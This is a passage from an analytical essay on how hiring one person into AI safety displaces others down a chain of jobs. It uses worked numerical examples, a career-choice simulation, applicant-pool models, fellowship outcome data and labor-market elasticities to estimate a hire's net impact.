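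The result is different if Ruth already works in AI safety. Suppose she has the university post, and Karl takes it over when she leaves for the nonprofit. If she moves, she produces 100 at the nonprofit and Karl produces 76 at the university, for a total of 176. If she stays, Karl gets the nonprofit post and produces 95 there, while she produces 80 at the university, for a total of 175. Her move leaves Lena and Omar where they were, so the net impact is the 5 gained at the nonprofit minus the 4 lost at the university, or 1.

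The effect on the field of hiring Ruth ahead of the same runner-up for the same post may therefore be 25.5 or 1, depending on where she came from. The nonprofit's own comparison of its finalists gives 5 in both cases. The effect is 25.5 if Ruth is a newcomer, because she adds a person to the field and everyone below her moves down. It is only 1 if she is a researcher changing jobs, because she just swaps places with Karl, and it hardly matters which of two similar people has the more important post.

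### Comparing Ruth with the last person displaced

There is a shortcut if all the posts are equally important. Let all three have a weight of 1.0. They produce 100 + 95 + 85 = 280 if Ruth joins and 95 + 85 + 60 = 240 if she doesn't, so she adds 40. Written as a chain, this is

(100 − 95) + (95 − 85) + (85 − 60) = 100 − 60.

Karl and Lena each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. That leaves only the newcomer and the last person displaced, however many people are between them. Tomasik relied on this when he revised his essay and compared Alice with the lowest-ranked person pushed out of the sector.

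Omar is the replacement-level candidate, the person only just able enough to get any post in the field. The term comes from baseball, where the statistic Wins Above Replacement estimates how many more games a team wins with a given player than with the substitute it would otherwise have called up. A writer on the EA Forum proposed judging careers in a similar way. Under this "replacement view", as the writer called it, a person's impact is what they produce in a post minus what the replacement-level candidate would have produced in it.

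The writer illustrates this with a hockey team that can sign either a star left winger or an equally good right winger. Its best left winger is nearly a star, but its worst is a liability. Its best right winger is mediocre for a top player, and its worst is pretty good for a bottom one. If the team compares each star with the player whose place he would take, it signs the right winger. But the left winger might help more, because everyone on the left moves down a place and the liability drops out of the team.

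The writer notes in a footnote that the near-star on the left would get less time on the ice, so the team would lose some of what he contributes. Similarly, Karl still works in the field after Ruth arrives, but in a post where his ability counts for less.

That is why the replacement view overstates Ruth's net impact when the posts differ. It gives 100 − 60 = 40, and the correct figure is 25.5. The reason is easier to see when the sum follows people instead of posts:

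| Person | Output if Ruth joins | Output if she doesn't | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| Karl | 76 | 95 | −19 |
| Lena | 42.5 | 68 | −25.5 |
| Omar | 0 | 30 | −30 |

The replacement view subtracts 60 for Omar, as if he would have had the nonprofit post, when he would have had the think tank post and produced only 30. But it subtracts nothing for Karl and Lena, who together produce 44.5 less than they would have. The second error is larger.

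Each person Ruth displaces therefore counts in proportion to how much their weight drops. Karl drops from 1.0 to 0.8, so he counts for 0.2. Lena counts for 0.3 and Omar for 0.5. The average of their abilities, weighted by these shares, is 74.5, so Ruth's net impact is 100 − 74.5 = 25.5.

The two simpler methods are the extremes of this average. The single comparison puts all the weight on Karl, which is right if everything he could do after losing to Ruth is worthless. The replacement view puts all the weight on Omar, which is right if the posts are equally important. Ruth's net impact can't be lower than the single comparison or higher than the replacement view, as long as employers rank everyone in the same order, the better people hold the more important posts, and those outside the field do no good or harm. In the example, her net impact is between 5 and 40.

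This range is useful because the nonprofit can estimate both ends without following the chain. It knows who came second, and it can probably imagine the weakest person who still gets hired somewhere in the field. But the EA Forum writer admits that the second estimate is harder than it sounds. If Ruth studies the inner workings of AI models, she could compare herself with the weakest person in that specialty, in technical safety research, or in the whole field, including governance. The right comparison depends on which jobs people move between when they lose out.

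The writer also had no proof that the method behind Wins Above Replacement, which compares players, carries over to the replacement view, which compares decisions. The writer gave only a 15 percent chance that people who want to do good would have noticeably more impact if they used the replacement view, and only a 20 percent chance that using direct impact or the single comparison leads people to substantially and avoidably wrong career decisions at least a tenth of the time.

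### A simulation of career choices

The same writer ran a simulation to see how often the different methods lead to the right career. Each run created two fields of people and jobs. People differed in talent, and some jobs let them get more done than others. The writer drew talent and job productivity from lognormal distributions, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. The most talented person got the best job, the next most talented the second best, and so on until the jobs ran out. People without jobs produced nothing.

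The writer then picked a random jobholder from each field to represent one person who could get a job in either field and had to choose. The correct choice was the one that led to more total output across both fields. The writer ran each of four scenarios 10,000 times, and the table shows the percentage of runs in which each method favored Field A.

| Scenario | Direct impact | Single comparison | Replacement view | Full count |
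| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both fields have 1,000 people and 100 jobs | 49.9 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| The same, but people in A are more talented | 69.6 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| A has 1,000 people and 100 jobs, B has 100 people and 10 jobs | 50.7 | 26.0 | 53.4 | 49.4 |
| A has 1,000 people and 100 jobs, B has 200 people and 100 jobs | 67.9 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 56.5 |

The single comparison is badly misleading in the third scenario. The fields are equally competitive and the full count favors A about half the time, but the single comparison favors A in only 26 percent of the runs. The next person down is usually much less talented in a field with ten jobs, but almost as good in a field with a hundred. The first link in the larger field is therefore small, but many more links follow it. Someone who used the single comparison to choose a research area would favor small areas too strongly.

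Direct impact does poorly in the second and fourth scenarios. The writer wasn't sure why it does poorly in the fourth. A likely reason is that in a field with ten applicants per job, everyone who gets hired is talented, including the person at the bottom who would be displaced. Direct impact counts the jobholder's talent but subtracts nothing for the talent of the people displaced.

The replacement view comes within about four percentage points of the full count in every scenario. This is weaker support than it looks, since the table shows only how often each method favored A, not whether two methods favored A in the same runs. In the first and third scenarios, a coin toss would favor A almost exactly as often as the full count does, yet it would choose the wrong field half the time. A large difference is more informative. In the third scenario, the single comparison's percentage is 23 points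 away from the full count's, so it must have picked the wrong field in at least 23 percent of the runs.

A method can also favor the right field and still be wrong about how much good the choice does. The jobs in the simulation weren't equally important, so the replacement view presumably overstated the gain, as it does for Ruth. If it overstates the gain by a similar amount in both fields, it may still favor the right one. But a funder deciding whether one more researcher is worth the salary needs to know the size of the gain. The writer also warned that the code might contain bugs.

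### When many people compete for the same posts

Unlike Ruth, who knew that her ability was 100, most people who apply for their first safety job have only a vague idea of where they would rank. A different model on the EA Forum starts from that uncertainty and covers people who leave other careers to look for work in AI safety. It assumes that in a given year there are K equally important jobs and N applicants, and that employers can see exactly how good every applicant is and hire the best K.

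Because the posts are equally important, the middle of the chain cancels. A newcomer who gets a post adds her own ability minus that of the weakest person who would otherwise have been among the K. One who doesn't get a post adds nothing. With N applicants including her, her chance of getting one is K/N, so

average gain from one more applicant = (K/N) × average net impact of a newcomer who gets a post.

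What the average gain is depends on how ability varies between people. Suppose first that abilities follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. This is a light-tailed distribution, meaning that very high abilities are rare enough not to dominate the total. The expected total ability of the best K out of N applicants is

Kμ × (1 + H(N) − H(K)),

where H(N) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. Going from N − 1 applicants to N raises this total by Kμ/N. Dividing by the chance of success, K/N, leaves μ.

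So a newcomer who gets a post adds as much as an average applicant would produce in one, however many people apply. This is because in an exponential distribution with mean μ, people above any threshold exceed it by μ on average. More applicants raise the standard of the people hired and of the person squeezed out by the same amount.

With 100 applicants for ten posts, the average hire has an ability of about 3.3μ, so net impact is about 31 percent of direct impact. With 1,000 applicants for the same ten posts, the average hire has an ability of about 5.6μ, and the share falls to 18 percent. In a light-tailed field, direct impact therefore overstates net impact more as the number of applicants grows.

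The other possibility is that ability is heavy-tailed, with a few people far better than nearly everyone else. The model represents this with a Fréchet distribution, in which a smaller value of the parameter α puts the best people further ahead. If α is greater than 1 and the number of applicants, N, is large, the net impact of a successful newcomer grows in proportion to N^(1/α). When α is 2, ten times as many applicants make the net impact about 3.2 times as large.

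In this case, average direct impact grows at the same rate as average net impact, so the ratio of net to direct impact levels off at about 1/α, which is half when α is 2 and a third when α is 3. Being hired from a very large applicant pool is then good evidence that someone is exceptional, and exceptional people are much better than whoever they displace.

Nobody knows which of the two cases is closer to the truth for AI safety researchers. Incomes and citation counts are very unequal, but ability could be much more evenly spread. Papers with many citations attract more of them whatever their quality, and rich people have an easier time getting richer.

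The assumption that employers can see ability perfectly also matters a lot. If they hired at random, a newcomer who got a post would on average be no better than the person she displaced, and her expected net impact would be zero under either distribution. Real employers are somewhere in between, because they have interviews and work tests but presumably find it hard to tell which of several promising people will turn out to be exceptional.

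The model also includes the cost of looking for a job. When the number of posts is fixed, each extra applicant leaves one more person without a post. The main example is a software engineer who stops donating $18,000 a year while she looks for a safety job. For the field as a whole, another applicant like her is worth having only if she raises its expected annual output by more than about $18,000. Her own calculation is different because she can apply for many jobs during her time off, so each application effectively costs her only about $690.

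This leads to far too many applicants in the heavy-tailed versions of the model. In one version, the best number of applicants is about 11,600, but about 178,000 people would find it worthwhile to apply. The exact figures don't mean much, since an earlier draft had roughly 30,000 and more than 400,000, and all of them are huge for a field of little more than a thousand people. But the excess appears in both drafts, and it comes from losses that a sum over the people who change posts would miss, because most of the people who bear them never get a post or displace anyone.

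### When people suit different posts

So far, employers have ranked people in the same order. But perhaps the nonprofit needs someone to run careful tests on AI models, the university group does theoretical work, and Karl is much better at theory than at testing. Let his ability at the university be 150, with everything else in the example unchanged.

Karl then produces 0.8 × 150 = 120 at the university, where Lena would have produced 68. The gain there is 52 instead of 8, so Ruth's net impact is 5 + 52 + 12.5 = 69.5. This is well above the 40 calculated under the replacement view, so her net impact no longer has to fall between 5 and 40. Most of it comes from Ruth keeping Karl out of a job he wanted more but was less suited to.

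Karl may instead be bad at theory, with an ability of 70, but the university hires him because it is impressed that he was a finalist at the nonprofit. He produces 56 there, 12 less than Lena would have, so the second link is now negative and Ruth's net impact is 5 − 12 + 12.5 = 5.5. The single comparison is 5 in both cases, because nothing has changed at the nonprofit.

A link can be negative even if nobody makes a mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* has an example with two people and two kinds of work:

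| Person | Impact in research | Impact in outreach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, they should both do it, for a total of 11. If there is one post of each kind, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8, because swapping them gives only 6. Carlie is better at research than Dave, and Dave is better at outreach than at research, but he gives up only 3 by leaving outreach, while Carlie would give up 5. Research is therefore Dave's comparative advantage, which 80,000 Hours defines as the job in which he does the most good after accounting for other people's responses.

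Carlie's decision to take the outreach post creates a chain with two links. The outreach post gains 3 because she is there instead of Dave, and the research post loses 1 because Dave is there instead of her. Her net impact is therefore 2. Someone who looked only at the outreach post would overestimate it, and someone who looked only at the research post would think she had done harm.

This works only if Dave responds to Carlie's choice. If he insists on outreach regardless, and a second person in outreach adds nothing, she does more good in research, where she produces 2 instead of zero. 80,000 Hours concludes that comparative advantage matters to the extent that people in a community know what others are doing, roughly agree on what is valuable and are willing to switch. The later links of any displacement chain depend on the same conditions. For example, Karl can't do excellent work at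 the university if he never hears about the opening.

Two people who know each other can compare their options. 80,000 Hours describes how Benjamin Todd and someone called Matt were each deciding whether to run the organization or earn money to fund it. They decided that Todd would be better at running it and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, although earning might have been the better choice for him if Matt's plans were ignored.

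Most cases involve at least three people, who are usually strangers. If Ruth takes the first of two jobs, Karl takes the second. If she takes the second, somebody else takes the first. To choose between them, she has to compare her output in the first job plus Karl's in the second with her output in the second plus the other person's in the first.

It can be worth taking a job that somebody else would do better. Another example from 80,000 Hours describes a good software engineer who could either donate part of her salary or do operations work at a nonprofit, where she would be about average. The other candidate for the operations job could go into finance and donate much more than the engineer could. The engineer should take the operations job. The nonprofit's operations might be slightly worse, but the larger donations from finance can more than make up for that.

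In AI safety, the largest link of this kind may come from people who can supervise others. The hiring managers MATS interviewed had too few of them. Suppose Karl is an experienced supervisor, but the nonprofit already has enough senior staff and would have used him as an ordinary researcher. If Ruth takes that job and Karl goes to a university group that has nobody to train new people, the group might take on several researchers it would otherwise have turned away.

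But then the links are no longer separate. Karl's value at the university depends on the newcomers he supervises, and theirs depends on him. The chain sum adds up the differences post by post, so it can give the wrong answer when the amount one post produces depends on who holds the others.

The example of Carlie and Dave shows how wrong adding can be. Suppose research and outreach are each useless without the other, so that the total is the amount of research times the amount of outreach. If the table's figures are the amounts they produce, putting Carlie in outreach and Dave in research gives 7 × 1 = 7. Swapping their jobs, which came out worse before, gives 4 × 2 = 8, so Carlie should do research after all. 80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation in an appendix, but with Dave producing 3 units of outreach instead of 4, so keeping Carlie in outreach is still better, by 7 to 6.

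## Where a displacement chain ends and how much its later links count

Ruth's net impact as a newcomer is 25.5 only if Omar, the last of the four people in her chain, does nothing of much value after he loses the think tank job. A small safety group might hire him for a post it has advertised for months and was about to give up on filling. He might found an organization, or become a software engineer and donate part of his salary to safety work. He might take an ordinary job and stop thinking about AI. Or he might join an AI company and help it build more powerful models sooner, which many people in the field think makes a disaster more likely.

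Here is what three of these ends do to Ruth's net impact if nothing else in the chain changes:

| What Omar does | Value of the end | Ruth's net impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fills a post with a weight of 0.4 that would have stayed empty | 0.4 × 60 = 24 | 49.5 |
| Leaves for unrelated work | about 0 | 25.5 |
| Does work that speeds up dangerous AI | −15 | 10.5 |

Ruth, Karl and Lena do the same work in every row, but Ruth's net impact is nearly five times as large in the top row as in the bottom one. If Omar's new work did more than 25.5 units of harm, Ruth would have done better to stay out of the field.

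The end of the chain also has to be counted at its net value, because someone else might have had Omar's job, whether he speeds up AI at a company or donates from an engineering job. Donations can also displace each other. When one donor fills most of a charity's funding gap, other donors may give to something else.

Founding an organization is harder to quantify because a founder creates posts for other people. If Omar's new group hires two people who would otherwise have left the field, and each produces 30, that adds 60, more than all the links before it. If it hires Lena instead, the think tank has a vacancy to fill. Many new groups also achieve little. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published work on hiring in the field, Weronika Żurek (2026) guesses that a few tens of organizations start each year and that perhaps only a few of them have much impact.

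Ruth's net impact also depends on how early the chain ends. Suppose the university would have left its post empty if Karl hadn't been available. He then produces 76 there that nobody else would have produced, Lena and Omar keep the jobs they would have had, and Ruth's net impact is 5 + 76 = 81. That answer was wrong in the earlier case because Lena would have taken the university job if Karl hadn't.

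Ruth can't know what Omar will do, so she has to use an average. If people like him have a 20 percent chance of filling an otherwise empty post and a 5 percent chance of doing the harmful work, and otherwise leave for unrelated jobs, the end of the chain is worth 4.8 − 0.75, or about 4. Those percentages are invented, and with real ones the end might be a modest correction for most hires, even though it can be the largest item in a particular chain.

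### Todd and Koehler on the person who misses out

In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Arden Koehler, a researcher at 80,000 Hours, asked Todd why someone at a nonprofit wouldn't simply be replaceable. Apart from the possibility that the person is better than the next candidate, his argument goes like this:

1. When someone takes a job, either somebody else would have done it or nobody would.
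2. If nobody would have, all the good done in the job is extra.
3. If somebody else would have, that person now has time for something else.
4. If that person cares about the same problems, they will use the time to do something else that helps.
5. So some extra good happens either way.

The two cases "balance each other out", as Todd put it, only if the displaced person's next job adds as much as the original one. Ruth adds 100 if the nonprofit would have found nobody else. If it would have hired Karl, who is equally good, she adds 24.5, all of it further down the chain. Her expected impact is about 62 if the two cases are equally likely, and about 32 if the second has a 90 percent chance. Her impact is positive in both cases, so Todd is right that she does some good, but his argument doesn't show how much.

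Most of the uncertainty is in step 4. Todd restricted it to jobs that people who care about the problem would otherwise do, and concluded that such jobs are better to take, other things being equal. He also thought this conclusion was common sense, because if everyone were always replaceable, nobody could achieve anything, yet the world makes progress. That argument is fair for a large number of people over many years, during which employers can create posts, but it is less helpful for one more applicant to a field that can't take on more people this year.

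Koehler objected that there might be only so many good posts. Suppose there are a hundred opportunities to do great work. If Ruth takes the last one, the person she beat can't go on to do something else as useful. Koehler therefore expected replaceability to matter more while organizations lacked the capacity to take people on. Todd agreed that this could happen, and later gave the example of British barristers. He believed their number was fixed, and their pay and conditions attract far more people than there are posts.

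However, a fixed number of posts weakens Todd's argument less than it seems to, because it removes only the value at the end of the chain. Ruth's chain has three posts for four people, and she still adds 25.5 when Omar does nothing useful afterwards.

Todd replied that there was a lower bound, because anyone who can't find a useful job can earn to give. Koehler added that this could just mean taking a moderately paid job and donating 10 percent. Todd then conceded that if donating does much less good than the job would have done, the person who took the job is more replaceable again.

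The bound may indeed be low. Suppose Omar earns $150,000 a year as an engineer and donates $15,000 of it, and that employing a researcher like him costs $150,000 a year. His donations pay for a tenth of another post like the one he lost. He would have produced 30 in that post, so his donations are worth about 3, and Ruth's net impact rises from 25.5 to 28.5.

It isn't strictly a lower bound, because Omar may not donate and the harmful end in the table is below zero. AI safety funders also have trouble spending the money they already have. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one fewer person to investigate grants usually means that millions of dollars go unspent for another year. A commenter on the post found this confusing and named five organizations that could make good use of another $10 million. If the commenter is right, Omar's donation does more good,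 because he can give directly to one of them.

Todd didn't think people should worry much about these effects when choosing a career. He guessed that replaceability might halve someone's impact, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how good an organization is or how well a person fits the job. That is sensible advice for someone comparing two jobs whose impact may differ tenfold. But in Ruth's case the reduction is about 75 percent, and it ranges from 50 to 90 percent if we change only the assumption about what Omar does next.

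### Where people go after a fellowship or a rejection

In 2020, Todd described AI safety research as a field where anyone above a certain level of ability could usually get a job, because many groups had money to spare. Displacement chains hardly exist in such a field, since Karl and Lena get the jobs they want whatever Ruth does. By 2026, this description no longer fit. Hiring managers interviewed for an EA Forum article that year reported hundreds of applications for single openings, including 670 for one. One manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage.

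The best figures on what people do next come from fellowships, programs of a few months that prepare people for jobs in the field, often through mentored research. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships. He estimated that about 80 percent of alumni were working in AI safety. About 11 percent of the people in the data had gone on to another fellowship. That share ranged from 7 percent for MATS, the lowest of the larger programs, to 20 percent for ERA, the highest.

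Clay worked out the 80 percent figure quickly, using AI tools and no formal definition of AI safety work, and two readers were surprised by how high it was. He also found people through LinkedIn, where those who have left the field may be less likely to mention a safety fellowship. MATS also reports about 80 percent for its own alumni, and says around 10 percent have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. But MATS is one of the most prestigious programs, and Żurek suspects that fellowships as a whole may do worse.

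Even if 80 percent was right for earlier fellows, it is unlikely to hold for those of 2026. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships that year. If 80 percent of them found safety jobs, the field would need 1,600 to 2,000 more jobs, but McAleese counted only about 1,100 people in the whole field in September 2025. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because some people do two fellowships and McAleese's count left out many academics. Even so, it is hard to believe employers have created posts that fast, so many of these fellows will probably end up in Omar's position.

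An older and smaller group shows how people move down their lists of preferred jobs. MATS followed up with participants in its spring 2024 extension program, most of whom wanted to join a leading AI company. It found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. By December 2024, 33 percent were doing independent research, 22 percent were pursuing a PhD and 17 percent hadn't found work. Only 6 percent were at technical safety organizations, and another 6 percent were building skills in industry outside AI safety.

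Independent researchers don't take a job from anyone, though they may compete with each other for grants. A PhD student takes up a place and some of a supervisor's time, but often not at an AI safety employer. People who miss out on a post can sometimes create a role for themselves, so displacement chains in AI safety may be shorter than the number of applicants suggests.

Little is known about how often people end up doing harmful work. In the comments on his post, Clay estimated that 4.5 percent of the fellows, or about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some of them presumably have little effect on how fast AI advances. In a 2024 survey by MATS, only 1.4 percent of alumni said they were working to make AI more capable. But fewer than half of the alumni responded, and those doing such work may have been less keen to answer.

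A commenter on these figures argued that the number could be far higher without doing net harm. If 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 work on safety, the ratio is 10 to 1. Adding 500 people to each side brings it down to 7 to 1. The argument assumes the safety side has room for 500 more people. If Ruth takes one of a fixed number of safety posts and Omar leaves for an AI company, the safety side stays the same size and the other side gains one person, so the ratio gets slightly worse.

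All of these figures cover people a program accepted. The evidence on people employers turned down is mostly anecdotal. The EA Forum article drew on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety. Seven no longer felt able to keep trying, and five had started building something independently, such as a consultancy or a paid service.

*Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online team* describes what happened to some applicants the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) turned down. One became a contractor there, and others received grants to work independently or learn new skills after the hiring manager recommended them. Another went to a conference because of an encouraging rejection letter, and then found a job elsewhere. The manager picked these cases to reassure nervous applicants, and the jobs weren't in AI safety. Still, the cases suggest that a runner-up's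 prospects can depend on whether the employer who turned them down will vouch for them.

Some chains also end only temporarily. If Omar does another fellowship and finds a safety job a year later, the field loses a year of his work instead of a whole career. He may then displace someone else, unless the field has grown enough by then to have room for both.

### Posts that stay empty

A chain can end usefully at a vacant post only if the displaced person can fill it. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that the European Commission's AI Office advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but the post was still empty in May 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office also had no head for its AI safety unit, though it had more than 125 staff and had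 attracted some well-regarded researchers to that unit. One more displaced person applying would probably have made no difference, since the Commission already had plenty of applicants.

Some AI safety employers would also explicitly rather leave a post unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person, according to people interviewed for the EA Forum article. Many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, as Żurek found in her unpublished research, although many accept less than 3 percent of their applicants.

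The jobs that are hard to fill tend to need experience. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, together distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A commenter on the grantmaking post asked why charities didn't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for them, and was told that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of experience. That requirement may be too strict, because some current grantmakers got the job soon after finishing their studies.

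Supervisors are the other main shortage. The managers who spoke to MATS Research said that a senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the mentoring suffers. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, as AI does more of it. A few larger organizations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

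Job advertisements are further evidence of this. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) lists 69 posts that eight AI safety organizations were advertising on June 17, 2026. About 46 percent had an explicitly senior title, and only 6 percent, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers. Eight organizations are a small sample, and an advertised post wouldn't necessarily stay empty.

So the 24 points in the table are probably too high for someone like Omar, the weakest person in the chain. A displaced person who does fill an otherwise empty post is more likely to be someone experienced near the top of the chain, such as Karl if he can supervise others.

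### The missing data on runners-up

Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, reviewed the results that 17 training programs had published. None had published a follow-up of its rejected applicants or of any other comparison group. Yet all of them score applicants numerically, reject most of them and have their contact details.

No program had published anything on whether employers could have filled the same posts equally well without the programs' graduates. The closest thing Thomas-Walters found was a remark by 80,000 Hours that it had helped employers find 15 people they weren't otherwise considering. She also found no public test of whether the field is short of good candidates or short of places for them. Such a test could use how long posts stay vacant, how many posts employers have to readvertise, and why managers say their searches failed.

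She proposed comparing people who just got into a program with people who just missed out, and checking 18 months later who works full-time on AI safety. The two groups should be similar because selection is imprecise. In one set of ratings of 60 junior researchers, the two who later did best had been judged "somewhat above average" and "below average". Most programs are too small to run their own study, so they would need to pool their data. A commenter who works with ML4Good, another training program, warned that the study would miss what matters most, since the top three participants often have more impact than the other twelve combined.

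This would at least show what happens to people who miss out on a fellowship. For jobs, Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the chosen candidate hadn't applied. Their answers would be good evidence about Ruth and Karl. To learn about Lena, somebody would have to find out where Karl went and ask the university the same questions. Nobody seems to have published data on the later careers of runners-up for AI safety jobs, let alone followed a whole chain.

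### When the later links can be ignored

Without such data, it would help to know how far down a chain someone needs to look. Let g be the gain from the first link, which is the 5 at the nonprofit in Ruth's case. Suppose that each link has a probability p of leading to another one, and that each is worth at most a fraction r of the one before. The second link then has an expected value of at most prg, the third at most (pr)²g, and so on. If pr is less than one, the expected gain from all the links can't be more than

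g × [1 + pr + (pr)² + …] = g/(1 − pr).

Counting only the first k links leaves out at most a share (pr)ᵏ of this limit. The table gives this share for two made-up pairs of values.

| Links counted | Left out if p = 0.7 and r = 0.8 | Left out if p = 0.4 and r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% | 20% |
| 2 | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.2% |

If p is 0.7, the average chain is about 3.3 links long, roughly the length of White's vacancy chains. The links after the second can then account for up to 31 percent of the limit, which is too much to ignore. If chains are short and the gains halve at each step, counting the first two links is enough.

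The gains in Ruth's chain are 5, 8 and 12.5, each about 1.6 times the one before, which breaks the assumption that gains shrink. If each further link had only a 70 percent chance of happening, the expected gain would be 5 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.49 × 12.5, or about 16.7. The formula with r at 0.8 gives a limit of only 11.4. With r at 1.6, pr is greater than one, so the formula gives no limit.

Whether real gains grow or shrink along the chain depends partly on how ability varies. Todd told Koehler and colleagues that he expected larger differences among the very best people than among average ones, and that a top candidate might easily have twice the impact of the next. If he is right, the first link will often produce the largest gain. But an employer with two nearly equal finalists knows that the gain from its own link is small, and it can't assume that the gains from the other links are even smaller.

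Another limit still works when gains grow. If each person is at least as good as the next, and no later post is more important than the second, then all the links after the first can add at most

w₂(a₁ − aₙ),

which is the importance of the second post times the difference in ability between the runner-up and the last person displaced. For Ruth, this is 0.8 × (95 − 60) = 28, and the later links actually add 20.5. They can therefore be ignored if Karl is hardly better than Omar, or if the other posts hardly matter.

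Todd similarly thought people could ignore what displaced candidates do next if the job is at an organization with an unusually high impact compared with what those candidates would normally do. If the nonprofit is so much better that the university and the think tank have weights of only 0.1, the later links can add at most 3.5. That is negligible compared with Ruth's direct impact of 100, but not compared with the 5 that remains after subtracting Karl's impact.

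Neither limit includes the end of the chain. Every chain has exactly one end, and its value doesn't shrink as the chain gets longer. If Omar goes on to do 15 units of harm, Ruth's net impact is 15 units lower whether he is fourth or fourteenth in the chain.

### When people further down have different priorities

Another reason to give later links less weight, from the post that named displacement chains, is that people further down a chain are less likely to share the priorities of the person who started it. Suppose Ruth cares about one cause above all others, and 10 percent of people in effective altruism agree with her. A long chain that stays within the movement will eventually reach people who are no more likely than average to work on her cause, so she should multiply the later gains by about 0.1. The factor may be somewhat higher, because she probably sees some value in other causes.

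A commenter objected that 0.1 was too low, arguing that other applicants for Ruth's job have shown interest in the same kind of work and their next-best options are probably close to her priorities too. The author agreed that this might be true of the next job, but expected the gain there to be small if someone else would have filled it anyway. The author still expected the factor for later effects to approach 0.1.

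In Ruth's chain, it makes a large difference who is right:

| Factor at the university | Factor at the think tank | Total gain by Ruth's standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 12.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.4 |

The author's reply corresponds roughly to the middle row, except that the gain at the university is larger than the gain at the nonprofit rather than small, even though Lena would have filled the post. The bottom row may be more accurate for a chain that stays within AI safety, where everyone has at least chosen the same broad problem.

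But people in the field disagree about what helps. In the comments on Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS mentioned serious disagreement about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers, is good or bad for safety. If Ruth thinks it is bad and Karl ends up working on it, she should count his link as a loss.

The author concluded that people with unusual priorities should prefer options whose largest gains come early, such as donating or taking a post that would otherwise stay empty. If the other applicants for a job care about very different things, it might even be better to let one of them have it. In theory, someone could also apply to the organizations whose causes they support least, to push other applicants toward better ones. The author rejected this because it probably wouldn't be the most effective option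 and would mean misleading the employer.

All of this depends on how confident Ruth is that her priorities are better than Karl's or Lena's. A funder that supports many kinds of safety work because it doesn't know which will succeed has much less reason to discount Karl's or Lena's work.

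## Whether market adjustment makes it unnecessary to follow the chain

Economists rarely follow individual workers from job to job. When someone joins a large labor market, pay falls slightly, employers hire slightly more people, and a few workers leave for other fields. Economists can estimate the total effect without knowing who moved where. If the AI safety labor market adjusted this way, nobody would need to trace what happened to Karl, Lena and Omar to estimate the effect of a hire.

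Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, made an argument of this kind in 2013. He gave a series of answers to the question of what difference it makes to take a job, each meant to be less naive than the last:

1. The difference is whatever the job itself achieves.
2. Somebody else would have done the job anyway, so what matters is the money it pays, plus anything the newcomer does differently from the substitute.
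3. One more willing worker slightly lowers pay, so employers hire slightly more people, and the total amount of that work rises a little.
4. In most industries it hardly rises at all, because workers easily move elsewhere when pay falls. That leaves the money again.
5. The people who move elsewhere displace others, who displace others in turn. Nobody can predict the sum of so many small steps by following them. But if the economy uses labor about efficiently both before and after the newcomer arrives, the sum must be roughly what one more worker adds at the margin, whichever job the newcomer took.
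6. Workers also care about things other than pay. Someone who chooses a job partly for altruistic reasons changes the mix of values that workers bring to the market, and this slightly changes which work people do.

Christiano said he didn't know whether the later answers were reasonable and hoped that people who understood economics better would take up the question.

Step 5 is the one that would make it unnecessary to follow the chain. Suppose a few hundred people would be equally happy testing AI models or working in computer security. If Ruth goes into testing, pay there drops a little and one of these people ends up in security. If she goes into security, the reverse happens. The same amount of each kind of work gets done either way, so it matters that she works but not which of the two jobs she takes.

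Christiano qualified this in two ways. Philanthropists and governments don't pay for economic productivity, so where they fund the work, a newcomer in effect does whatever these funders reward at the margin. Workers also differ in skill, so a new researcher adds to the supply of research rather than to the supply of labor in general.

### How many jobs one more worker adds

Step 3 depends on how strongly employers and workers react to pay, which economists measure with elasticities. The elasticity of demand, e_D, is the percentage by which employers increase the number of jobs when pay falls by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply, e_S, is the percentage of workers who leave when pay falls by 1 percent. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's 2014 article for 80,000 Hours explains with diagrams why one more willing worker adds somewhere between zero and one job to a field. The number is

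jobs added = e_D/(e_D + e_S).

Kuhn had already written out this fraction, although he used it for the share of the gains that goes to applicants rather than employers.

Here are two made-up cases for a field of 1,000 workers who each earn $150,000:

| | Workers leave easily | Workers are attached to the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e_D | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| e_S | 2 | 0.5 |
| Extra jobs if pay falls by 1% | 5 | 15 |
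| Workers who leave if pay falls by 1% | 20 | 5 |
| Newcomers this makes room for | 25 | 20 |
| Fall in pay that makes room for one newcomer | $60 a year | $75 a year |
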